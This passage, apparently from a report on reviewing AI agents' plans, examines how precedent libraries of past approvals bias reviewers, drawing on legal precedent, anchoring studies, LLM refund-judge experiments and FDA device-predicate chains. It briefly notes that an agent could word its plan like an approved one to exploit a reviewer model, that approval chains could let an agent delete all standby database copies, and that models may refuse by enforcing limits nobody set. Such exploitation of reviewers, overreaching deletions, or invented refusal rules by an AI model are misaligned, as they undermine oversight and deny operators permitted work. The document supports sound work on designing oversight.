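American lawyers had this problem long before computers, and one answer was the digest. Editors summarize each point of law that a case decides and file the summary under a numbered topic. A lawyer can then find cases on the same question even if they use different words, much as a reviewer could look up every ruling with c2. Chen and Zhang consider such indexes worth their cost in law, but used embeddings because online communities don't have indexes like these. If a digest's editors file a case under the wrong topic, or no topic exists yet for the fact that decided it, few people will find it.

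Another answer was to make fewer precedents. In 1964 the policy-making body of the federal courts urged judges to publish only opinions of general value as precedent. Federal appeals courts now leave more than four-fifths of their decisions "unpublished". Anyone can read these decisions online, and lawyers may cite any issued since 2007, but they generally do not bind later judges. An operator could similarly keep routine repeats such as Ruling D in the log but out of the precedent library.

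The drawback of leaving opinions unpublished is that a court may face the same question again and be free to ignore its earlier answer. In *Anastasoff v. United States* (2000), a taxpayer argued for a refund even though the claim had arrived a day late. The same appeals court had rejected that argument in an unpublished opinion eight years earlier, and three judges held that the Constitution required them to follow it. The full court later vacated their decision because the government had paid the refund, which left the constitutional question open. Judges also have to choose what to publish before they know which questions will come up again.

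Restatements go further and replace many cases with a summary. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, has condensed case law into numbered rules with comments and examples since the 1920s. Its rules bind nobody until a court adopts them. The summaries leave out most of the facts and some of the disagreement, and the drafters can change the law while summarizing it. In 1965 the Institute published a rule that made sellers liable for dangerously defective products even if they had been careful. Few courts had adopted such a rule at the time, but most states later did.

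### When to replace a cluster with a rule

Current evidence suggests that a language model shouldn't write a restatement of a precedent library every night. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it had already solved without help. The model turned them into general lessons, revising its notes after each puzzle. When it used those notes to solve the same puzzles again, its accuracy fell from 100 percent to about 54 percent. When it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. In a longer test, it scored 43.2 percent with notes that it kept rewriting and 76.6 percent with the original records.

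The notes often lost the conditions under which a lesson applied. Ruling A could easily become "staging copies are safe to delete after a test", which omits where the snapshot is stored. *SkillZip* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by merging repeated instructions only if the merged version keeps their preconditions and checks, and by keeping links that let software restore the originals.

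So a person should write the rule, or at least approve it, after looking at the whole cluster. The rule could be "approve if p1 and p2 are present and c2 and c3 are absent", which covers the same four combinations as Ruling A and so authorizes nothing new on the listed factors. Software must also be able to check every condition. Yang found that extra handwritten rules raised accuracy from 48 to 56 percent overall, but added nothing in the categories where harmless and harmful actions looked alike. A rule can include c2 because software can check it in the access logs, but it usually can't include whether the user would have wanted the deletion.

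It is harder to say how many agreeing rulings are enough. Chauhan and colleagues' system extends a lesson to a whole category after it holds in three contexts, and makes it universal after five. Those thresholds are far too low for a permission to delete data, since a rule that is wrong half the time would pass three tests in a row one time in eight.

A better threshold is based on the cost of a mistake. In the earlier example, a wrong approval costs $20,000, so skipping a $20 review makes sense only if the chance of a wrong approval is below 0.1 percent. To be 95 percent confident of that, reviewers would have to investigate about 3,000 randomly chosen plans that fit the rule and find that all of them deserved approval. If a 48-hour delay on deletions cut the cost of a wrong approval to $200, the acceptable chance of error would rise to 10 percent, and 29 plans would be enough. Making deletions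 easier to undo may therefore do more to justify a rule than collecting more rulings.

Once the rule is in force, ordinary search results can leave out the rulings it was based on, which frees space for cases the rule doesn't cover. Those rulings should stay on file, because anyone who later adds an exception to the rule will need to check it against them.

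## How similar past cases pull reviewers off course

Even when the search finds Ruling A, reading it can lead to a worse decision, because an earlier case may influence the reviewer more than its relevance to the new plan justifies. Psychologists call this anchoring, though they often use the word for the influence of a number, such as the first price in a negotiation. The most useful experiments on people involve doctors, who learn from past cases, and judges, who are supposed to follow them. Researchers have also begun to run similar experiments on language models.

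### Doctors and look-alike patients

An electrocardiogram is a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and a doctor's reading of it should depend mainly on the trace. In *Influence of a single example on subsequent electrocardiogram interpretation*, Hatala and colleagues (1999) taught 41 medical students and 27 residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) with traces that each came with a short story about the patient. They then gave everyone new traces, some of which came with a story like one from the lesson but had a different correct diagnosis. The residents read 46 percent of the traces correctly when the story was unfamiliar and 23 percent when it resembled an earlier one. The students did equally well either way.

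*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) describes an experiment in Rotterdam with 36 medical residents, half in their first year and half in their second. The residents first evaluated the diagnoses in six written cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases on first impressions, four of which looked like earlier cases but had a different diagnosis. Second-year residents scored an average of 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alikes and 2.19 on the other cases. They also gave the diagnosis from the first round twice as often for the look-alikes as for the other cases. First-year residents did better on the look-alikes, averaging 2.03, than on the other cases, where they averaged 1.42.

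The residents then diagnosed the look-alikes again, using a structured review of the findings. The average score rose from 1.55 to 2.03 for second-year residents and from 2.03 to 2.31 for first-year residents. No group diagnosed the cases again without the structured review, so some of the gain may come from having a second try.

In both experiments, the earlier cases misled the more experienced group, probably because people must know something about a disease before a new patient can remind them of it. If so, an engineer who has ruled on fifty staging copies may be at more risk than a newcomer. But the groups were small, so the pattern could be due to chance.

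Reading about a disease can lead doctors to misdiagnose cases that resemble it, even if they haven't seen an earlier patient. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases, then diagnosed written cases six hours later in what seemed to be a separate study. They averaged 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other one.

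The effect doesn't always appear. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) used the Rotterdam method with 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States and found no significant effect. The study had more than three times as many participants as the original experiment but used different cases, so the effect probably depends a good deal on which cases researchers choose.

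### Judges who hardly followed precedent

Precedent should influence judges more than a chance resemblance influences doctors, because following precedent is part of a judge's job. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war-crimes appeal. They varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the facts about the defendant.

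Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries. The legal question was what counts as aiding a war crime. Each judge received briefs from both sides, the agreed facts, the trial judgment, the statute and one earlier decision, which the computer picked at random from three:

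- a decision that argued at length for a reading under which the conviction should stand
- a decision that gave weak support for reversing the conviction
- a decision that gave very strong support for reversing it, because it was a disguised version of the real court's ruling on exactly the same facts

Judges who read the strongest precedent for reversal upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges who read the precedent against it. The difference was five points for the weak precedent. Either difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16 and 0.19). The difference between likable and unlikable defendants was nine points (p = 0.06).

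The results don't rule out a real effect, because the statistical uncertainty ranges from a slight effect in the wrong direction to a fourfold change in the odds of upholding the conviction. The published version, *Judges in the Lab* (2021), has "No Precedent Effects" in its subtitle, but its abstract more fairly calls the effect "barely detectable".

Chinese judges were an exception, even though China's highest court forbids judges to cite most earlier decisions. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) reports that 60 percent of the judges who read the strongest precedent for reversal reversed the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 percent of those who read the other two precedents. By a rough calculation, the Chinese judges alone could account for the whole six-point difference.

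In *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 US federal judges a more ordinary case, about a car accident. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

The judges' written reasons did not reliably show what had influenced their decisions. In the 2016 experiment, they discussed the precedent, which had no detectable effect, and did not mention the defendant's character. In China, only 29 percent of the judges mentioned the precedent, though it had apparently changed many of their decisions. So an operator can't tell whether Ruling A influenced a later reviewer by checking whether the reviewer cited it.

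### Why doctors and judges may differ

The experiments measured different things. The doctors' cases were designed so that the earlier diagnosis was always wrong for the new patient, so any influence from it was an error. But the judges' precedents were legal authorities that deserved some weight, so a judge might have been right to follow one or stubborn to ignore it.

The judges also read arguments from both sides, whereas a resident working from first impressions has nobody arguing for another diagnosis. They took 35 minutes on average and had to give reasons. In every country, they tended to start with the facts and the briefs and study the precedent later. Many had probably formed a view by then, and across the seven countries combined, most upheld the conviction whichever precedent they read.

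Careful deliberation can't be the whole explanation, because the same judges were open to anchoring. After the appeal, they set a prison sentence, and the instructions gave an example sentence of 10, 25 or 40 years. Judges who saw a longer example tended to give a longer sentence. The correlation was weak, at 0.16, but unlikely to be chance.

Spamann and colleagues point out that precedent plainly matters in some real cases. After the US Supreme Court recognized same-sex marriage as a constitutional right in 2015, every US court followed the decision. Everyone agreed on what it meant, and lower courts knew that a higher court would reverse them if they didn't comply. The judges in the laboratory didn't face the threat of reversal, and many real precedents are much less clear than the 2015 decision.

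Nobody has tested these explanations side by side. If they are roughly right, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on a plan that looks like Ruling A is in the resident's position and may follow a ruling that doesn't apply. An engineer with a full file and an hour to read it is closer to the judge's position and may ignore a ruling that does apply, unless somebody checks.

### Models as judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the appeal from the 2016 experiment to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The 31 federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment behaved much like the model. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, describes several attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like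 a judge. The model still dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant when they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and when they told it outright to consider sympathy.

In an April 2026 lecture, covered in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described another experiment, in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors of fact or law, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner still wants people to decide cases that could go either way, and borderline plans are often such cases.

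The experiment varied the precedent as a whole, so it can't show whether GPT-4o responded to the earlier court's reasoning or only to which side had won. An operator who wants past rulings to be binding may still want a reviewer like GPT-4o, but the difference matters when a recorded outcome is wrong or when the old case only looks like the new one.

### Changing only the recorded outcome

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of past cases' outcomes and facts separately. In each test, a model read a company's written policy, a customer's request and three past cases, and then approved or denied the request. The researchers changed either the outcomes or the facts of the past cases and kept the request the same. They used borderline requests, which they chose because one model, DeepSeek V4.1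 Flash, had approved them in one to three of four trial runs.

In one example, a customer asked the game store Steam to refund a game bought nine days earlier. The customer had played it for three hours before an update removed the advertised co-op mode. Steam guarantees a refund only within 14 days of purchase and under two hours of play, and considers other requests at its discretion. The three past cases were nearly identical to this request, except that each had a clear reason to refuse it. One customer wanted money back for in-game currency, another had a cheating ban, and the third had owned the game for 200 days and played it for 120 hours.

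DeepSeek approved the refund in one of six tries when it saw no past cases. It never approved when the past cases were marked "deny", but approved all six times when the same cases were marked "approve". In one of those answers, it cited "similar past cases" as a reason.

Yao and colleagues ran the test on 65 requests under nine policies paraphrased from real ones, and on 34 requests under policies they invented. The table gives the changes in approval rates, in percentage points.

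| Change to the past cases | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes from deny to approve, invented policies | +53.7 | +31.2 | +30.9 |
| Outcomes from deny to approve, real policies | +41.7 | +32.7 | Not tested |
| Facts from deniable to approvable, no outcomes shown, real policies | −26.2 | −21.0 | Not tested |

When DeepSeek reasoned at length before answering, the effect of the outcomes fell from 55 to 38 points. But it also became much stricter in general. With no past cases, it approved 25 percent of requests, down from 54 percent. This strictness may explain some of the reduction in the effect.

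### Why good examples led to refusals

The last row of the table shows a surprising result. When the outcomes were hidden, past cases that deserved approval made the models less likely to approve the new request. In the Steam example, the approvable cases were copies of the request in which the customer had played for between 40 minutes and an hour and a half. A customer with three hours of play stands out next to three who stayed under the two-hour limit.

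The good examples might have corrected DeepSeek's judgment by helping it notice a real weakness in the request. To test this, Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests from the written policy alone. If the examples were correcting mistakes, they should have lowered approvals mainly for requests that people would deny. Approvals fell by 23.3 points for those requests and by 24.6 points for requests that people would approve. With about 20 requests in each group, the true drops could be further apart than this. Still, approvals clearly fell where people thought approval was right, so in those cases the examples moved the model away from the human answer.

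Yao and colleagues offer two explanations but can't distinguish between them with their data. The model may have read the approvable cases as a list of what a good request contains, then counted anything missing from the new request against it, whether or not the policy required it. Or the approvable cases may have raised the model's standards.

Either habit would lead a reviewer to misapply Ruling A. Suppose three approved deletions all had snapshots less than an hour old, and the new plan has one from the night before. Under Horty's result model, the older snapshot only leaves the decision open. An AI model that treated it as a reason to refuse would enforce a one-hour limit that no reviewer chose.

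The full results for DeepSeek on the real policies show how the two effects combined:

| Facts of the three past cases | New requests approved when past cases are marked "approve" | When no outcome is shown | When past cases are marked "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvable | 44.1% | 33.1% | 5.6% |
| Deniable | 73.6% | 59.2% | 28.7% |

The highest and lowest figures come from records whose outcomes contradict their facts. A fortiori reasoning would produce roughly this pattern, since a company that refunded somebody with a weaker claim should refund this customer too. Some of the apparent anchoring may therefore be sensible reasoning from false records. But this can't explain the gap between the rows when no outcome was shown, which was about as large even though the model saw no decisions to reason from.

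Accurate records affected the decisions too. DeepSeek approved 55.1 percent of the requests with no past cases, 44.1 percent when shown three correctly recorded approvals, and 28.7 percent when shown three correctly recorded denials. Adding a library of correct rulings could make a reviewer stricter overall, which an operator might mistake for better judgment.

### Near-copies and other cases

Yao and colleagues then replaced the near-copies with cases written for a different request under the same policy. Switching the outcomes now changed approvals by 9 points instead of 43. The effect of the facts fell only from 29 points to 22, a drop that could be due to chance.

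The recorded outcome of an old case influences reviewers most when the case looks almost identical to the new one. Similarity search is designed to find such cases, so when it works well, it returns the rulings with the most influence. An operator wants that influence when the match really is close, but it is dangerous when the old case differs in one decisive fact, as Ruling A differs from a plan to delete a copy that another team is using.

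The pull also seems to be strongest on close calls. In a test with cases borrowed from other requests, switching the cases' outcomes made no difference to requests that DeepSeek always denied on its own. It changed the approval rate by about 13 points for requests that DeepSeek sometimes approved on its own.

### From refunds to agent plans

Refund requests resemble borderline plans in that both involve a written rule that doesn't settle the case, a set of facts, and a choice between approving and refusing. But in the study, the model made each decision in a single answer, using a short fact sheet it could take as verified. A plan reviewer may be able to open the access logs, and one who finds that another team is using a copy may not care how Ruling A came out. The study can't show how much the pull weakens when the reviewer can investigate.

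The past cases also had no reasons or conditions attached, and all three always had the same outcome. Ruling A's record includes the reasons that the agent made the copy and that a snapshot could restore it. These reasons might help a model see when the ruling doesn't apply, or they might make the approval more persuasive. The models in the study had instructions to apply the written criteria, whereas an operator with binding precedents would tell them to follow past rulings. No customer in the study was trying to exploit the effect, but an agent might do so by wording its plan like an approved one.

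The effects may well run in the same direction for plans, since they appeared in every model that Yao and colleagues tested for them. Their sizes probably won't be exactly the same.

Yao and colleagues describe two other experiments, both from 2026, in which earlier judgments affected models' later ones. Temkit found that the positive or negative slant of earlier turns in a conversation shifted how 12 models judged a fixed item, mostly when they were unsure about it. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that showing a model an earlier score for an item pulled the model's own score toward it. An operator who wants a second opinion should therefore hide the first reviewer's answer from the second. Starting a new conversation for each plan would also be prudent, so that a run of easy approvals can't influence the next decision.

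### Hiding or rechecking the outcomes

Yao and colleagues also tested remedies for false records. They built a store of 468 past cases, changed some outcomes to the wrong answer, and used a keyword search to pick three cases for each of 34 borderline requests. The second and third columns below show how many percentage points DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the false outcomes, compared with its decisions when the store was accurate. The last column shows its accuracy on 44 simple cases with a known answer when a random quarter of the outcomes were false.

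| What DeepSeek saw | A random 25% of outcomes false | The 25% that searches rank highest false | Accuracy on simple cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases as stored | 18.3 | 40.2 | 94.7% |
| The same, with an instruction to work out each past decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 | 97.0% |
| The same, with a majority vote of four answers | 17.6 | 43.1 | 97.7% |
| Past cases without outcomes | 2.9 | 16.7 | 96.2% |
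| Past cases with outcomes that a model had decided again | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 | 94.7% to 97.0% |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 | 89.4% |

The measure is imperfect, since even decisions made without past cases score 7.8 and 18.6, but some differences are large. When the false outcomes were among the cases that searches rank highest, neither the extra instruction nor the vote helped. All four votes came from a model that had read the same false records, so they shared the same error.

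Hiding the outcomes removed most of the effect of random errors, but it leaves the effect of the facts. It also discards the decision, which is the reason for keeping a precedent. A reviewer who read Ruling B without its outcome would learn that an agent once wanted to delete a shared copy, but not that somebody refused.

The other remedy was to have a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, without seeing the stored outcome, and show the new answer instead. This worked best by the measure in the table, but it missed its goal on the measure that Yao and colleagues had chosen in advance, which also counted new errors by the rechecking model. The goal was to cut the shift by at least 70 percent when a random quarter of the outcomes were false. The four versions cut it by 31 to 50 percent, and none of those reductions was clearly different from zero.

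Rechecking also makes decisions somewhat less stable when the stored records are accurate. In that case, 22 to 30 percent of decisions differed from a decision based on the stored outcomes. Asking again with the stored outcomes gave a different answer 15 percent of the time, and only one of the four versions of rechecking clearly exceeded that rate.

For a precedent library, it would make more sense to recheck each ruling once, before filing it, and ask a person whenever the recheck disagrees with the original ruling. The rulings that turn up in the most searches deserve the closest check. Rechecking can catch poor judgment, but it can't catch factual errors in the record. If the record wrongly lists the snapshot as being on separate storage, a second model will read the same record and approve the deletion again.

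### Comparing cases more carefully

Warning reviewers about anchoring probably isn't enough. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) note in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* that courses on bias sometimes made doctors more aware of it but largely failed to improve their diagnoses. Telling people to slow down may not help either. In the experiment by Staal and colleagues, residents averaged 115 seconds to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 seconds to reach a wrong one. An operator can't use the time a reviewer spends on a plan as a measure of care.

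Mamede and colleagues tried teaching 91 second-year medical residents in Brazil what separates diseases that look alike. In a two-hour exercise, half practiced on cases of jaundice and half on chronic diarrhea. For each case, the residents listed the findings for and against several diagnoses, along with findings they would have expected but didn't see. They marked the findings that fitted only one disease, then compared their lists with those of experts.

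A week later, the residents read a case of either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, then diagnosed patients who resembled it but had something else. Residents who had practiced on that group of diseases averaged 0.40 out of 1. The others averaged 0.24 and gave the misleading diagnosis twice as often. The two groups did about equally well on cases with no misleading example beforehand, so the training had helped with particular look-alikes rather than with diagnosis in general.

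This is the best available evidence for requiring reviewers to state how a new plan differs from a precedent, although it concerns training given a week in advance, not a question on a form. Rulings A and B, which differ only in c2, would make a good exercise for a new reviewer.

Including the question "How does this plan differ from the precedent?" on a review form might help people, but it could lead a model to make more unjustified refusals. The models in Yao and colleagues' study may already have given too much weight to differences from the approvable cases. It would be safer to ask only about the listed factors, and to count a difference against the new plan only if the plan has an unfavorable factor that the old one lacked.

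Another option is a structured second look, which raised scores in the Rotterdam experiment. But *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, a review of such methods, cites an experiment with dengue fever cases in which reflection did not always correct the misdiagnosis. A second look may not help much unless people know what to look for.

Showing the reviewer cases from both sides could plausibly help. A refusal should offset some of the influence of three approvals, and comparing the two draws attention to the fact that separates them. None of these experiments tested this as a remedy. The judges who barely responded to precedent had briefs from both sides, but so did every judge in the experiment, so there is no group to compare them with. Requiring every search to return a refusal may also lead the reviewer to mistake a clear case for a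 close one, because a routine plan will arrive with a refusal that hardly resembles it.

### Deciding first

The simplest remedy is for reviewers to decide before they see any past rulings. The experiments on doctors, judges and refunds don't test this directly. The judges' habit of studying the precedent late is suggestive, but they chose their own reading order.

A reviewer who has just read Ruling A may assume that the new plan also has a good snapshot, much as the residents misread a heart trace because the patient's story sounded familiar. So the reviewer should check and record the plan's factors before consulting past rulings. Software can then work out whether any ruling settles the plan under Horty's models. If one does, the reviewer's impression of how similar the cases look has no role in the decision. This order adds no work, because somebody has to establish the factors anyway.

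If no ruling settles the plan, the reviewer can write down a provisional answer, read the most similar rulings, and then confirm or change it. A reviewer who changes the answer should name the factor that prompted the change. The drawback is that the reviewer does most of the work of a full review before getting any help from past rulings, which can improve accuracy. In the refund study, DeepSeek was right on 89.4 percent of the simple cases without past cases and on about 95 percent with them, even though a quarter of the stored outcomes were false.

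People may also cling to a provisional answer once they have written it down. With a model, an operator can avoid this by running it twice in separate conversations, once with the past rulings and once without. If the answers differ, a person should review the plan. Two runs cost little compared with the $20 review in the earlier example, but they wouldn't catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

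An operator can also measure how much past rulings sway a model by borrowing Yao and colleagues' method. The operator would collect 50 old borderline plans and have the model decide each one several times, with the past rulings' real outcomes, with those outcomes reversed, and with no outcomes shown. No agent carries out the plans, so a wrong answer does no damage. If reversing the outcomes changes the approval rate by 40 percentage points, the model is relying heavily on how the old cases came out, and the operator shouldn't let it approve deletions based on a precedent alone. The same test works on engineers, but each engineer should see only one version of a plan, because they would notice if it came back with the outcomes reversed.

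## How a line of approvals can drift

A reviewer can carefully compare each new plan with the last approved one and still end up far from the original authorization class. Each plan differs a little from the one before, and no single difference seems to justify a refusal. Each approval then becomes the standard for the next plan. The class drifts, widening until it covers plans that nobody would have approved at the start.

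Small increases in risk compound quickly. Suppose a reviewer notices that a plan is riskier than its precedent only if the difference is more than 20 percent. After ten approvals, each for a plan 20 percent riskier than the last, the risk is about six times that of the original precedent (1.2¹⁰). A reviewer who compared every plan with the original precedent would notice at the second step, when the risk was 44 percent higher.

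### From test data to standby databases

The class in the running example covers "data from non-production systems". A plain case is test data that the agent generated on a staging server, with a snapshot on file (p1 and p2). Each plan in the chain below keeps the previous plan's features and adds one.

| Step | New feature | Factors | Does the previous approval settle it under the result model? | Features beyond the plain case |
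|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ruling A) | The data is a copy of customer records | p1, p2, c1 | No | 1 |
| 2 | The server also runs reports for managers, from other data | p1, p2, c1 | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | The server would take over, using this copy, if the live database failed | p1, p2, c1 | Yes | 3 |
| 4 | The plan deletes the copies on all three such servers at once | p1, p2, c1, c3 | No | 4 |

By step 4 the agent is deleting every standby copy of the live bookings database. If the live database then failed, customers couldn't book anything until engineers restored a snapshot. The wording of the class doesn't clearly forbid the deletions, because customers don't depend on a standby server until the live one fails.

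The result model, under which an old approval settles only plans that are at least as strong, would have stopped step 4 for a full review because the deletion of several systems (c3) is new. The reviewer may still approve the plan after comparing it with step 3 and finding only one difference. If so, the number of factor combinations that past rulings authorize doubles from 4 to 8 of the 64.

Under the model, the reviewer must approve step 3, because the list has no factor for what else a server does. Only a cap on distance from the original class would catch this step. If the operator allows at most two features beyond the plain case, step 3 goes to the people who wrote the class. The cap works only if somebody notices and records the server's other job, even though no factor covers it.

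The result model prevents one kind of drift on the listed factors. If Ruling A settles a second plan, and the approval of that plan settles a third, then Ruling A also settles the third. So when precedent requires each approval in a line, the case for approval never gets weaker on those factors. Drift comes from approving plans that the reviewer was free to refuse, and from facts missing from the list.

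### Clearing a device by comparing it with an earlier one

US medical device regulation has relied on chains of this kind for 50 years. Most new devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. *Beyond the 510(k)* reports that about 99 percent of the more than 155,000 devices authorized since 1976 took this route. The manufacturer names an earlier device, called the predicate, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) sets out the test:

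1. The two devices must have the same intended use.
2. If they also have the same technological characteristics, they are equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

A predicate can be a device that was on sale before May 28, 1976, or one that the FDA has since moved out of its highest risk category. It can also be a device that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route, which is how chains form. The test requires comparing a new device only with its predicate, not with the first device in the line.

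Manufacturers can't rely on a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded. They can still rely on one that its maker has recalled, since most recalls are voluntary.

Some predicates have many descendants but little public evidence behind them. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each, including Mersilene Mesh, which was on sale before 1976 and had 183. None of the 11 had clinical data in the FDA's public files. Two predated the law, six had no summary on file, and the summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but outsiders could not check it. A precedent library would have the same problem if reviewers had extended Ruling A 183 times without anyone recording its facts.

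### Recalled predicates and later recalls

Two studies published in the medical journal JAMA in January 2023 examined whether problems pass from a predicate to the devices that rely on it. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* began with 156 devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I recalls are the most serious kind, for products with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44 percent) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

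The researchers also studied 265 later devices that had used one of the 156 as a predicate. Devices whose predicate had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as matched controls (95 percent confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

The other study, *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4 percent of them had been recalled in one of the two most serious classes.

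| Difference in the predicates | Change in the chance of a recall |
|---|---|
| Three or more ongoing recalls, compared with none | +9.3 percentage points |
| One standard deviation more predicates | +1.25 points |
| Newest predicate older by one standard deviation | −0.78 points |

The first figure is imprecise (2.8 to 15.8 points) because only 0.8 percent of the devices, about 280, had predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. In the last row, devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls, so old precedents are not necessarily bad ones.

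Neither study shows that a bad predicate causes later recalls. Some kinds of device are more dangerous than others, and a new device is usually the same kind as its predicate, so both may be recalled for the same reason. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it. RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory specialists, quoted an expert, Henry, who pointed out that a recall can follow a later change to a product or an unforeseen event. A recalled predicate may therefore have been sound when the FDA cleared it.

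The studies also did not measure how far each device was from the start of its chain, so they are better evidence that problems can pass from one device to the next than that a chain drifts away from its starting point. They still justify an easy precaution. Before relying on Ruling A, a reviewer should check whether anything has gone wrong with the deletions it authorized.

### AI devices whose predicates did something else

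The clearest evidence of drift comes from software that uses AI to read medical images. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced the predicates of 98 such products. The 73 that flag urgent scans or point out possible abnormalities had kept the same function along the chain. The other 25, which help with diagnosis, all descended from either QuantX, which looks for breast lesions, or OsteoDetect, which looks for broken bones.

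One line of approvals runs from QuantX to Koios DS for Breast, which assesses breast lesions on ultrasound, and then to EchoGo Pro, which detects coronary artery disease on ultrasound. The first two products cover the same disease and the last two use the same type of image, but QuantX and EchoGo Pro have neither in common. Another line runs from OsteoDetect to Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms and became the usual predicate for later breast products. A third runs from a fracture detector to a product that detects collapsed lungs.

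These mismatches don't show that the products are unsafe. The FDA reviews performance data when a new device's technology differs from its predicate's, so EchoGo Pro's clearance did not depend on the comparison alone. Youssef and colleagues compared the products' stated functions, not patient outcomes. But the FDA's definition of OsteoDetect's category was limited to suspected fractures, and the agency still cleared a breast cancer detector through that category.

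Large jumps between a device and its predicate seem to be a minority. *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with 510(k) applications, found that at least 85 of 1,457 clearances, about 6 percent, had a predicate for a different body region. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* looked at 24 intensive care products that had used the 510(k) route. Most differed from their predicates in small ways, such as a better algorithm or a narrower group of patients. Three had predicates for different conditions, body parts and image types.

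Small changes can also add up over several generations. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found that the AI's task changed frequently along the chains of approvals, especially in radiology. More than a third of the devices it studied descended from products without AI.

The chains grow quickly too. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) studied the devices authorized in 2024 and found that the median predicate was 2.2 years old. At that pace, a chain gains four or five links in a decade. Only 14 of the 141 main predicates supported more than one new device that year, so manufacturers keep moving to new devices for comparison. An agent that proposes ten deletions a day could build a chain of four or five links in half a day.

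### What the route saves

The strongest argument for the 510(k) route is speed. In 2024 the median AI-enabled device took 151 days to get through it, compared with 372 days for De Novo, the route for new kinds of device that have no suitable predicate. In fiscal 2025 the FDA received 4,151 submissions under 510(k) and 69 De Novo requests, according to its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. The FDA would need far more reviewers to treat every device as new. The 510(k) route is also cheaper because manufacturers need less evidence. The lower cost matters to small businesses, which made 51 percent of the 510(k) submissions.

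Serious recalls are also rare. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 11 of 3,194 devices in that specialty (0.3 percent) had a Class I recall. If that were the ordinary rate, a sixfold increase for devices with a recalled predicate would still put their risk at only about 2 percent.

The FDA reserves its most demanding review, premarket approval, for the most dangerous devices. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) examined 28,556 devices and found that, at any given time, those with premarket approval were 7.3 times as likely to have a high-risk recall as those from the 510(k) route. Because the two groups differ in how dangerous they are, this is weak evidence about which review is better.

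Full review also has limits. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation* describes research by Mooghali and colleagues on 193 high-risk devices that had premarket approval. Most device and trial characteristics known before approval were not significantly associated with later recalls. Some failures appear only when a device is in use, whichever review route it took.

AI may weaken the case for the route. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that equivalence makes little sense for learned models and that the FDA should regulate medical AI as a drug or create a separate center for it. The recall figures don't settle that argument. In the count of 903 AI-enabled devices, 43 (4.8 percent) were recalled, half of them within about 1.2 years of authorization. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found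 that recalls were uncommon but came early and mostly involved products without clinical validation. This suggests that the route misses some failures that testing could have found.

An operator who applies the speed argument to AI plans should also check what error rate is tolerable. In the earlier deletion example, approvals could be followed without review only if the error rate was at most 0.1 percent. Even the 0.3 percent recall rate in plastic surgery would be too high, although a recall isn't the same as a wrong approval. The argument works much better for deletions that engineers can easily undo.

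### The FDA's advice on choosing a predicate

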